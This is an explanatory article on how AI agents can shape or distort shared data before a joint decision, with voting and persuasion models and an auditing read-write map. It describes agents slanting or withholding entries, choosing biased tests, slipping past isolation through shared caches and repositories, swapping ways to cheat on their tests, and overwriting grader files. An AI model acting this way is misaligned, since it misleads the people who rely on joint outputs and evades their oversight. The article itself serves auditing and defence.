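# How AI agents can manipulate the data they share before a joint decision

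## What it means for agents to shape the data they share

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, directs a series of actions. It searches, opens files or runs code, then reads the result and picks the next step. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Developers often put several agents on one job. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides up a research question, subagents search in parallel, and the lead compiles their findings into one report. Subagents can also save long findings to a file system and give the lead only a reference, so that less information is lost when findings are passed along.

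In a small version of that workflow, a company wants a report that recommends one of two suppliers, A or B, and gives the job to three agents. Each agent searches a different set of documents, writes what it finds into a common notes file and reads what the others have written. Each then drafts a recommendation, and the report recommends whichever supplier at least two drafts favour.

The notes file is a *shared store*, which is any file, memory, cache, message board or dataset that more than one agent can read and at least one can write to. An *entry* is one item an agent has written there. The recommendation is the *joint output*, the single answer, decision, document or allocation the group produces. The two-out-of-three count is the *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns the agents' separate outputs into the joint output.

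Shared stores take many forms. Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of agents that use a common task list and a mailbox file for each agent. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a log to which coding agents add short entries, marked FACT for a finding and FAIL for an approach that did not work. No agent can edit an old entry. On ten long command-line tasks, two agents with this log solved 93.3%, compared with 81.7% for a single agent using the same model, and they took half the time. With four agents, accuracy fell by three to four points. Mao and colleagues attribute this to each agent building less of its own solution, which makes integration errors more likely and lets a defect in one shared result reach several submissions.

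Aggregation rules also vary. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers majority consensus, simple voting, ranking, approval voting (an agent may back several answers) and a neutral judge agent that reads all the final answers and writes a new one. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for software vulnerabilities, compared notes on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings counted. Having a lead agent write up everyone's findings is also an aggregation rule, even though it can't be written as a formula.

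### The two-stage model

The workflow has two stages. In the sharing stage, agents read the store and write to it. In the output stage, each agent produces its own output, and the aggregation rule combines them.

Let $\theta$ be the correct answer and $s_i$ the private evidence of agent $i$, which only this agent holds until it shares it. Let $D_i$ be the part of the store that agent $i$ reads, which is usually less than the whole store. The agent's output is $v_i = g_i(s_i, D_i)$ for some function $g_i$, and the joint output is $y = F(v_1, \dots, v_n)$, where $F$ is the aggregation rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent's context combines the results of running the same search on its private memory and on the shared one, so an entry that no search returns has no effect on anyone.

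Three things describe each agent in this model:

- Its information is $s_i$, $D_i$ and whatever it knows about the other agents and the aggregation rule.
- Its actions in the sharing stage are to write an entry, choose what goes in and what stays out, overwrite something where the store allows it, or write nothing. In the output stage it chooses $v_i$.
- Its payoff is whatever its instructions or training reward. This may match the group's assigned goal, or it may not, as when one agent's prompt also tells it to win business for supplier B.

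*Shaping* means changing the joint output by changing what other agents read. An agent's own vote also affects the joint output, but that is ordinary participation. An entry that another agent reads and ignores does not count as shaping either. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of an ignored entry. Two agents with unrelated sums happened to save their results under the same name, so one result replaced the other. The agent whose result was replaced read the new one, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted its own answer, 52.

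In real systems, drafts go back into the store, and agents revise them after reading each other's drafts. The model then applies again each round, with the outputs of one round among the entries of the next.

### Honest influence, error, strategic shaping and manipulation

Most shaping is what a shared store is for. For example, one agent finds that supplier B missed a third of its deliveries and records this, and the other two change their drafts. This is honest influence, because the entry reflects what the agent's evidence supports and the others are better off for reading it.

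Errors travel by the same route. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between the origin of a fault and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent forms a wrong belief about the state of the task and sends it to another, and the belief then leads to an action. It is harder to distinguish honest influence from error when an agent accurately passes on a bad source. Suppose a search tool returns a corrupted delivery figure and the agent copies it unchanged into the notes. The entry is false, though the agent has done nothing wrong. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents that use tools, does not count such a case as deceptive if the model had no reason to recognise the corruption. For an auditor, it is a data error that needs to be fixed at the tool.

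*Strategic shaping* is shaping that depends on what the agent gains from the result, whether or not the agent consciously intends this. It can be hard to identify because an error can also benefit the agent by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a system that flips two coins. One coin decides whether it trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks exactly like a cover-up, but the false report results from the coin flips and does not depend on what the system gains from it.

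Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare false reports that benefit the model with false reports that don't. A trader that denies a real trade keeps its gains, but it gains nothing by confessing to a trade it never made. If a model leans towards the false report only when it would benefit, the benefit is probably part of the cause. If it errs equally in both directions, it is just inaccurate. The same comparison works on the supplier notes. A tester can run the job many times, with the agent gaining from B in half the runs and from A in the other half, and check whether the slant in its entries changes with the supplier it gains from.

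*Manipulation* is strategic shaping that makes the shared data a worse guide to the truth or to the group's assigned goal. Strategic shaping can also make the data a better guide. For example, an agent that wants B to win and has good evidence for B may search harder and document the evidence better than a neutral agent would, which benefits everyone.

A true but one-sided summary falls on this boundary. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and so mentions real, recent plane crashes. The equivalent in the notes file is an entry that lists B's four good quarters and omits the two bad ones. Every summary omits something, so omission alone doesn't show that the entry is manipulative. *AgentDecept* has a usable standard, under which silence amounts to concealment when the agent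 knew the missing fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the reader a false understanding.

A one-sided entry should be judged by what its readers know from its label and the rest of the store, as well as by its text. For example, the Claude Code manual includes a sample prompt for a teammate to play devil's advocate. If that agent's entry is labeled as the devil's advocate's case for B, the other agents can discount it and look for the other side. The same words under the heading "Summary of supplier records" make the store a less reliable guide.

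### Why definitions disagree about intent

The definitions above leave out conscious intent, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes it. The paper defines manipulation by its process, as influence that works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason. Requiring intent has the advantage of excluding accidents. Carroll and colleagues give an example of an accident that could otherwise count. A system trying out actions at random may once do something covert and harmful that its objective happens to reward. Calling that manipulation seems too broad, since the system does not do it consistently.

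Other authors define the problem by behaviour and effect, mostly because they can observe those. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a team based mainly at Peking University, calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own. This definition doesn't require intent. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one axis of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure it and that the most direct tests need access to a model's goals and how it represents the world.

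*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a test from Ward and colleagues that defines intent in terms of choices. An agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, if an agent slants its notes toward option B, but stops when told that B will win whatever the notes contain, it was slanting them to get B chosen. This is close to testing whether an entry depends on what the agent stands to gain, and an auditor can do it without any theory of machine minds. The test requires repeated, controlled runs, because a single log will rarely show whether an entry was strategic.

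A case from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, shows how much the definition can matter. In their simulated consultancy, agents worked on a client proposal by email. Some raised ethical concerns. Others, busy with narrow sub-tasks, ignored those emails and then left the objectors out of later ones, so the agent that collected everyone's contributions became less likely to refuse the job in the final proposal. A definition that requires a plan to suppress dissent probably excludes this, since Shen and colleagues attribute it to failures of coordination, but the effect on what the final writer read was the same as if there had been a plan. Whether it was strategic shaping depends on whether the agents would also have dropped colleagues whose objections helped their sub-tasks, which we can't tell from the transcripts.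 Whether it was manipulation depends on whether the group's assigned goal was only the client's profit or also included the developer's rules of conduct.

### Three agents, two options

A simple calculation shows how much the sharing stage can matter. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better supplier, and each agent's private evidence points to the better one 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' evidence.

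If each agent votes on its own evidence, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This is the three-voter case of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Karge (2026) states in *Bridging Dependence* for an odd number of equally competent voters who choose between two options. If they vote independently and do better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

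If the first agent writes an honest entry and the other two copy it, all three votes reflect one agent's evidence, and the group's accuracy falls to 70%. Copying is reasonable for each copier individually, because the entry and its own evidence are each right 70% of the time, so only the group becomes less accurate.

If the first agent always writes B, whatever its evidence, and the others still copy it, the group always picks B and is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

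| First agent | Other two agents | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on its own evidence | Vote on their own evidence | 78.4% |
| Always votes B | Vote on their own evidence | 70% |
| Writes an honest entry | Copy the entry | 70% |
| Always writes B | Copy the entry | 50% |

Full copying is an extreme assumption. In Karge's more flexible model, each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability $\pi$ and otherwise uses its own judgement. With the first agent as leader, the group's accuracy is $0.7 + 0.084(1-\pi)^2$ if the entry is honest and $0.5 + 0.2(1-\pi)^2$ if it always says B. If each reader copies half the time, these accuracies are 72.1% and 55%, so even moderate copying causes most of the accuracy loss that full copying would. Adding agents may not help. When the entry is wrong, a reader votes correctly only if it ignores the entry and its own evidence is right, which has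 probability $0.7(1-\pi)$. Once $\pi$ passes two sevenths, about 29%, this probability drops below one half, and a larger group becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer. Karge's general bound gives the same threshold.

This can happen even when readers don't copy blindly. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who absorb each other's evidence before they vote. If the same evidence for one side reaches every juror, and it outweighs any evidence a juror could have started with for the other side, no juror votes for the other side.

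*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how much real models copy each other by having populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs one after another, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. Seeing the counts pulled choices away from independent judgement in all 13 models. When the songs were also sorted by count, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, again in every model. The study doesn't supply a value of $\pi$ for supplier reports, because song taste has no right answer and more capable models herded less, but it does make it hard to assume that $\pi$ is near zero.

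Suppose the company now protects the vote by checking that each agent votes once, that nobody alters a ballot and that the count is correct. In the 50% case every check passes, because the two copiers voted as they meant to. Throwing out the first agent's ballot would not change the result, since the other two still vote B. When three agents vote independently and all agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343 out of 0.370), so an auditor who sees only the ballots would take a unanimous vote as strong evidence. Here, though, the vote is always unanimous and is right only half the time. That rate is the same whether the first agent writes B because it gains from B or because a broken script always fills in B. The auditor cannot tell from the ballots which it was, and on any single run the entry has an even chance of being true.

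## Mapping who writes what other agents read

To find out what influenced a vote, an auditor needs more than the ballots. The auditor has to know what each agent read before it voted, who wrote it, and who could have changed it before the agent read it. A read-and-write map sets this out in a table, with a row for each shared store and columns for who can read it and who can write to it.

Computer security has used a similar table since 1983, when Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* used one to find covert channels, which are paths for passing information between programs through something nobody thinks of as holding data, such as the lock on a file. The table has a row for everything that more than one program can touch, and marks which operations read it and which modify it. Only something that can be both read and modified can carry information. In the worked example, a program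 with permission only to read a file can still send a signal by opening it or leaving it closed, because a second program can't lock the file while it is open.

Kemmerer then adds indirect reads. If a login program reads the password file and updates a list of active users, anything that reads the list also depends on the password file. Kemmerer sorts each path into one of four categories: the two programs already have a permitted way to communicate, nothing useful can pass, the sender and receiver are the same, or there is a potential covert channel. Kemmerer drops the permitted paths because the aim is to stop leaks. An auditor looking for shaping has to keep them, because a slanted entry in the notes file reaches other agents through a permitted path.

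### Drawing the map

Adapted to agents, the procedure has six steps:

1. List every shared store. Work from the running system as well as the design document, since Kemmerer found that a written description can't reveal every channel.
2. For each store, mark who can read it, add to it, overwrite or delete entries, and change their order.
3. Note whether entries carry an author, and whether the agents can alter that field.
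4. Add the indirect reads, and follow each path until it reaches the joint output or stops.
5. Label each path as intended, unintended, harmless, or one agent reading its own work.
6. Test the paths that matter, and check the logs to see which ones agents have used.

In step 2, it is easy to overlook the order in which the store returns entries. If agents see only the five newest matches when they search, an agent can hide an entry without deleting anything, by adding five more on the same subject. The timing of writes also matters. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) distinguishes when one agent's write becomes visible to the others from how a reader should reconcile conflicting versions, and points out that nobody has formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. The map should at least record which version survives when two agents write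 under the same name.

For step 3, *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, gives each entry a useful set of fields: an identifier, its content, an owner, a list of who may see it, references to its source and to any earlier entries it draws on, and an optional trust label. With a timestamp added, these fields give the entry's *provenance*, the record of who wrote it, when, and from what source. A search that ranks entries by content alone can return one that fits the question but draws on a source someone has since withdrawn.

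Testing is useful because agents that are supposed to be separate may still be able to share data. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, audited 14 deployments of agents for paths between runs that should have been independent. With mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they used only the tools an agent would have to pass three new markers between two separate containers, the sealed environments in which agents run code. A similar attempt failed with Harbor, which gives each run its own network. The audit showed which paths were open but didn't measure how often agents find them, so a map needs separate marks for "can read" and "has read".

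The second mark depends on logging reads, which many systems don't do. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs an episode in which OpenAI agents exchanged notes on a public German wiki for software developers during a timed evaluation. The archive of edits contained 3,103 user names. The wiki operator's request log, which also covers page views and searches, contained 7,254. Of those, 2,578 never saved an edit or opened an edit form, so an auditor with only the edit history would have missed them.

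Even a complete read log can't show that reading a page had any effect. Of the newcomers to the wiki who adopted the other agents' labelling, 40.2% had previously requested pages that used it, compared with 31.7% of those who didn't adopt it. Lütje at first took this as a sign that the labelling spread through reading, but withdrew the claim because agents that choose similar pages may also behave alike for other reasons.

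### Stores nobody meant as channels

Designers usually remember to map the notes file and the message queue. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, observes that people often overlook the traffic between agents because the end user never sees it. The map should also include several less obvious stores.

A cache stores results so that repeat requests are faster. When agents share one, the first to request a result determines what the others get. A semantic cache also reuses a stored answer for any request that is similar enough to an earlier one. According to *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), the loose matching that makes such a cache useful also makes it prone to collisions, in which different requests match the same entry, so an agent can receive the answer to someone else's question. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation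 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared package cache in July 2026. Many of these were about ways to cheat on the agents' tests.

Scratch folders and application accounts are a problem when separate sessions share them, because one agent can then read what another wrote. Wu and colleagues examined a web-browsing set-up in which each agent had its own browser session, but the sessions used the same accounts on the same applications. Anything one run saved could still be there for the next. Agents can also share data through public code repositories. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model using them to coordinate across separate test runs.

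Agents read logs when something breaks, so logs are an input as well as a record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Agents that run computer infrastructure also read telemetry, the measurements a system produces about itself, which outsiders can affect just by sending requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks that used misleading telemetry to get such agents to harm the systems they run.

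Graders' records are the least obvious case, because grading happens after the work and seems separate from it. In the scoring code for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task had separate result files but shared a workspace, and their test confirmed that one attempt could overwrite the other's results. If scores decide which outputs count, or if agents read them before trying again, a grader's file can affect the joint output more than any note does.

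### Four agents and one scratch store

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether agents would communicate through a store when nobody had told them that other agents existed. Each run had four agents. Two of them each had a different number and had to add up its digits, which gave one agent C_A and the other C_B. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. The remaining two agents had short problems they could solve alone.

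The instructions described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", meant to save agents from repeating their own work. In each of up to 20 steps, an agent could list the names of saved values, read a value, save one, or submit an answer. Entries did not show who wrote them. The instructions also told each agent to keep working through obstacles and "check your workspace again before submitting".

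One run with OpenAI's gpt-6-astra went like this:

| Step | Agents 0 and 2 (one half each) | Agents 1 and 3 (separate problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both list the store and find it empty | Both list the store and find it empty |
| 1 | Agent 0 saves C_B = 34; agent 2 saves C_A = 39 | Agent 1 saves eighth_term = 52; five seconds later agent 3 saves eighth_term = 77, replacing it |
| 2 | Both list the store again and see each other's entry | Both read eighth_term and get 77 |
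| 3 | Agent 0 reads C_A; agent 2 reads C_B | Agent 1 submits 52 and agent 3 submits 77, both correct |
| 4 | Both list the store once more | Finished |
| 5 | Both submit 39 × 34 = 1,326, which is correct | Finished |

Agents 0 and 2 coordinated through traces left in a shared medium, which is called *stigmergy*. Researchers first described it in termites building nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of an ant that leaves a scent trail on its way back from food. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it without any ant signalling directly to another. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out Heylighen's general account, which has four parts: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace, and a stimulation rule that links the trace to what agents do next. Lütje contrasts this with a blackboard system, an old AI design in which programs also share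 a workspace but a controller decides which of them acts next. Without a controller, an auditor can't find all the paths by inspecting a single component.

Abrahamsson and colleagues disrupted the medium, the trace and the stimulation rule in turn, in two separate implementations. A researcher in the same group built the second from a written protocol, without access to the original system. In the figures below, the original comes first.

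In one test, each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, and nothing else changed. With gpt-6-astra, joint success, meaning that both agents submitted the right answer, fell from 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in the other to 0 of 50 in both. The agents couldn't tell that their stores were private. They kept saving their halves of the information, and they listed and read their own stores more often than before, looking for a value that never arrived.

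The stimulation rule depended heavily on the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed it, runs in which any gpt-6-astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both implementations. Every agent still looked at the store once, at the start, when it was empty. With the clause, 99 and 97 of the 100 paired agents looked again after their partner had saved something, and without it none did. The clause also affected the traces themselves, since without it paired agents saved a half in only 28 and 23 of 50 runs. An auditor should therefore read the prompts as well as the file permissions, because a routine instruction can determine whether agents use the access they have.

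A model that never writes to the shared store may still be very easy to influence through it. In the original implementation's main experiment, Google's gemini-3.7-flash never saved its half to the store in 100 runs, and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 did so in 9 of 50, so their agents almost never read each other's work. This was probably not caution, because both models read and used the partner's value in nearly every run when the researchers put it in the store beforehand. Across all models in the main experiment, agents went on to read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs in which a listing showed one.

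The two implementations agreed within their margins of error in 15 of the 16 conditions of this follow-up. The exception was gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model, whose agents read each other's entries in 33 of 50 runs in the original implementation but only 6 of 29 valid runs in the second. In the second, the model often put several actions into one reply. The software rejected those replies, which removed many agents that were about to save something.

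### What a read across agents shows

When agent 1 read eighth_term, it was only going back to a name it had chosen itself, as it would have done alone. A log that compares the writer of a value with its reader would still record this as one agent reading another's work, but the read is evidence only that two agents picked the same name.

Such collisions can distort a whole set of results. When the second researcher used different task wording, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano appeared to read across agents in 17 of 50 runs, although none of its agents listed the store. In 61 of the 76 reads, the reader had used the same name earlier, and most of the names were generic, such as "calc" and "temp". No run ended in joint success. Counting only reads of names that the reader had never written to reduced the 17 runs to 2, and a monitor should apply the same filter. The map should still record the collision,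 because it lets one agent overwrite another's data. Agent 1 noticed that 77 was wrong, but another agent might not.

The experiment shows influence through a store, but not manipulation. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave no agent a reason to distort anything, and the pair succeeded because the saved values were correct. The agents don't seem to have written for an audience and were probably just keeping notes. With the recheck clause, gpt-6-astra's paired agents saved a half in 50 of 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Without it, they saved one in 28 and 23 runs with a shared store and 27 and 20 with a private one.

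It is hard to say how often this would happen in an ordinary deployment. All four agents in a run used the same model, the tasks were short, and the task text gave each agent the names to look for, C_A and C_B. Agents that had to guess another agent's file names would probably find less.

### A map for the supplier team

An entry's *reach* is the number of drafts it can change, and it matters even when every entry is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several people from one shared memory or conversation history. In one example, a user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this, then applies it to a later user who meant the calendar year, and gives the wrong count of patients. Across three datasets, honest entries of this kind changed 57% to 71% of later results. Ordinary rates may be much lower, because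 Yang and colleagues chose conventions that could cause errors, paired them with related tasks, and tested only the older GPT-4o model.

Suppose the supplier company's three agents now cover deliveries, prices and contracts. The deliveries agent keeps a summary at the top of the notes file. All three agents load this summary at every step and find the other notes by searching. A reviewer agent passes or fails each draft, and the drafting agents read its comments before revising. A script counts only the drafts that pass.

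In the last column, the first number counts the drafting agents that normally read an entry directly, and the second also counts those the entry can reach through other stores.

| Store | Who reads it | Who adds entries | Who can overwrite, delete or reorder | Author recorded? | Drafts reached: directly / in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file: summary | All three, at every step | Deliveries agent | All three | No | 3 / 3 (**widest**) |
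| Notes file: other entries | Any agent whose search returns them | All three | All three | No | 0–3 / 3 |
| Search cache | Any agent that repeats a search | Search tool, for whoever asks first | Search tool | No | Usually 1 / 3 |
| Deliveries agent's scratch folder | Deliveries agent; the others can open it | Deliveries agent; the others can too | All three | No | 1 / 3 |
| Run log | Prices agent, when a tool fails | Every tool | Any tool | Tool name only | 1 / 3 |
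| Drafts folder | Reviewer and counting script | Each agent, its own draft | Each agent, its own draft | Yes | 0 / 3 |
| Review file | All three, before revising; counting script | Reviewer | Reviewer; the three agents can too | Yes, but editable | 3 / 3, plus the count (**widest**) |

Every row can reach all three drafts, because whatever one agent reads can end up in the notes. On an indirect path, an agent has a chance to notice a mistake before passing it on. The summary and the review file reach every draft without that check, so the company should look at them first when deciding who may write where. The scratch folder and the review file also have permissions that nobody intended, which the company can correct straight away. The company can confirm how far an entry reaches by running the job with and without it, as Yang and colleagues did, and repeating both versions enough times to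 separate the entry's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

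## Working out when an agent gains by distorting shared data

The read-and-write map shows which entries can change the most drafts. An agent has a reason to distort one of them only if it expects a better result from doing so. For each distortion open to the agent, the expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = E[u \mid \text{distort}] - E[u \mid \text{honest}] - qc$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff from the joint output, $q$ is the chance that someone catches the distortion, and $c$ is what the agent then loses. An auditor can often estimate $u$ from the agent's instructions and training, without knowing how the agent reasons.

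### What the first agent gains

In the earlier three-agent vote between suppliers A and B, each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time. The first agent's instructions now reward it when B wins, whatever the truth, so its expected payoff is the chance that B wins.

If the agent is honest, B wins 50% of the time, because nothing in the set-up favours either supplier. If the agent only casts a false vote, B loses only when the other two both vote for A. They do that 49% of the time when A is better (0.7²) and 9% of the time when B is better (0.3²). The average is 29%, so B wins 71% of the time. If the agent also writes a false entry and both others copy it, B always wins.

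The agent can also do well without writing a false entry. Suppose it always votes for B but records its evidence only when that evidence favours B. The other agents copy an entry if they find one and otherwise use their own evidence. B then wins 81.5% of the time.

| First agent | Other two agents | B wins | Group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest entry, honest vote | Copy the entry | 50% | 70% |
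| No entry, always votes B | Vote on their own evidence | 71% | 70% |
| Writes only evidence for B, always votes B | Copy an entry if there is one | 81.5% | 65.8% |
| Always writes B and votes B | Copy the entry | 100% | 50% |
| Always writes B and votes B | Know its bias and ignore the entry | 71% | 70% |

These are averages over all runs, and in half of them the agent has nothing to lie about because its evidence already favours B. In the other half, a false vote raises B's chances from 21% to 63%, and a false entry that both others copy raises them from 0% to 100%. A penalty for false entries has to outweigh that. If a reviewer catches one false entry in ten and the result stands anyway, the agent must lose more than ten times what it gains from a win for B. (The section on rewarding accurate reports deals with payments.)

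The last row shows what happens when the readers learn about the first agent's instructions. An entry that always favours B carries no information, so they ignore it, and B's chances drop back to 71%. Assuming that readers always copy the entry slightly overstates this drop. If each reader copies with probability $\pi$, B wins with probability $1 - 0.29(1-\pi)^2$, which is already 93% when $\pi$ is one half. The remaining 21-point gain comes from the false vote, so readers can't remove it by distrusting the notes file.

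These readers lose nothing by ignoring the entry, because they do better on their own evidence. Ignoring it is a worse policy when the biased agent holds facts that nobody else has. How much readers can still learn from such an agent depends mainly on what they can check.

### When readers cannot check the claims

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In every equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

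For example, suppose the first agent alone knows what share of B's deliveries arrived on time, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The readers want an accurate estimate, but the agent wants their estimate to be 0.12 too high. If the readers took exact figures at face value, the agent would add 0.12. If they subtracted 0.12 to correct for this, it would add 0.24, and so on, so no exact figure is credible.

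An agent can still credibly send one of two rough messages, "below 0.26" or "0.26 or above". Readers then estimate the share at the midpoint of the stated range, 0.13 or 0.63. An agent that knows the share is 0.26 would like an estimate of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers the lower estimate when the share is below 0.26 and the higher one when it is above, so it has no reason to send the wrong message.

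With a smaller bias, the agent can credibly say more. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formula for this case. If the bias is $b$, each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, and the largest possible number of intervals is

$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{b}} \right\rceil$$

This gives seven intervals for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04, three for 0.08 and two for 0.12. From 0.25 upwards there is only one interval, and the message carries no information. The first agent in the voting example is in that position because it gains from B whatever the truth. The 71% in the last row is the cheap-talk result. An auditor can put some trust in a broad claim from a slightly biased agent, but should not rely on its precise figures.

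### When agents can hide evidence but not forge it

Many shared stores are stricter than this, because each entry has to link to a document that other agents can open. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models this with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom finds that a sceptical buyer learns everything relevant from the salesman, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

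In the supplier example, an independent audit has given B a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the first agent can publish the score or say nothing. If readers responded to silence by assuming the average, 3, the agent would publish a 4 or a 5. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the agent would gain by publishing a 3 as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the agent would also publish a 2. Only a 1 stays unpublished, so readers can infer that silence means a 1.

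The same scepticism helps in the voting example. If the readers know that the first agent has evidence, they can treat a missing entry as evidence for A and copy that. B's chances then fall from 81.5% to 50%, so the agent gains nothing by staying silent.

The argument works only if readers know that the evidence exists. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves open what happens when the buyer can't. Ronald Dye took up that case in 1985. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes his model as one where the sender can only reveal the truth or say nothing. When readers can't tell whether a silent agent has evidence, an agent with unfavorable evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has none.

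Suppose B has no audit in 20% of runs. An agent that publishes only scores of 3, 4 and 5 publishes nothing in 52% of runs, 20% because there is no audit and 32% because the score is 1 or 2. If readers count an unaudited supplier as a 3, they should expect a missing score to be about 2.1. That is better than 1 or 2, so the agent keeps hiding both, and readers can't prevent this even though they understand exactly what the agent is doing.

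A company can restore the pressure to disclose by showing readers what information the agent had. If the run log records that the agent opened B's audit, readers can again infer something from the agent's silence about the score. Requiring a "searched and found nothing" entry also helps, as long as someone can check it against the log.

Limited space causes a separate problem. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only $k$ of the available pieces of data, and the salesman shows the $k$ most favourable. The buyer infers that everything else is no better than the worst item shown, but doesn't learn how bad it is. Likewise, if an agent's summary has room for only five findings, its readers can't tell how bad the omitted ones are.

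### When the agent chooses the test

An agent that must report every result truthfully can still choose what to measure. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse a prosecutor who chooses an investigation and has to report its full outcome to a judge. The prosecutor gains from choosing the investigation even though the judge knows its design and updates correctly on the result.

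To move their example to the suppliers, change the prior so that B has only a 30% chance of being right for the job, and suppose the readers choose B if they think that chance is at least 50%. With no test they always choose A. With a perfect test they choose B 30% of the time. The agent that gains from B runs a test that B always passes when it is right for the job and passes with probability 3/7 when it isn't. Over 100 jobs, the results look like this:

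| | B is right | A is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes, readers choose B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Test fails, readers choose A | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After a pass, B is right in 30 cases out of 60, which is just enough for the readers to choose it. They therefore choose B 60% of the time, although nobody has made a false statement. Their choices are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if they had ignored the test and always chosen A, so only the agent benefits.

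In practice, a test can let through every good supplier and many bad ones without looking suspicious. This happens, for example, if the agent counts any delivery within two weeks as on time. The agent could get a similar effect through how it chooses the date range or search terms.

The agent gains less when readers demand more confidence before choosing B. For a prior $p$ and a threshold $t$ above it, the agent can get B chosen at most $p/t$ of the time, so with a prior of 30%, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% lowers the maximum from 60% to 40%. The gain also depends on the decision having a threshold at all. An honest test can change how widely readers' beliefs spread around the prior, but not their average belief. If the company divided its order in proportion to the readers' belief in B, B would get 30% of the order on average under any such test.

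Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. An agent that runs several tests and reports only the passes breaks this assumption by hiding evidence. Guarding against this requires sceptical readers and a complete log of the tests. The company can also stop the agent from exploiting the choice of test by setting the test before the agent sees any data.

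### When rival agents reveal more

A company might try to prevent distortion by pairing an agent that gains from A with one that gains from B. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works for senders who provide verifiable information. If readers reason strategically and know both what evidence is relevant and what each sender wants, they may not need competing senders, because their own scepticism can be enough. If readers lack that knowledge or skill, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the lack when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

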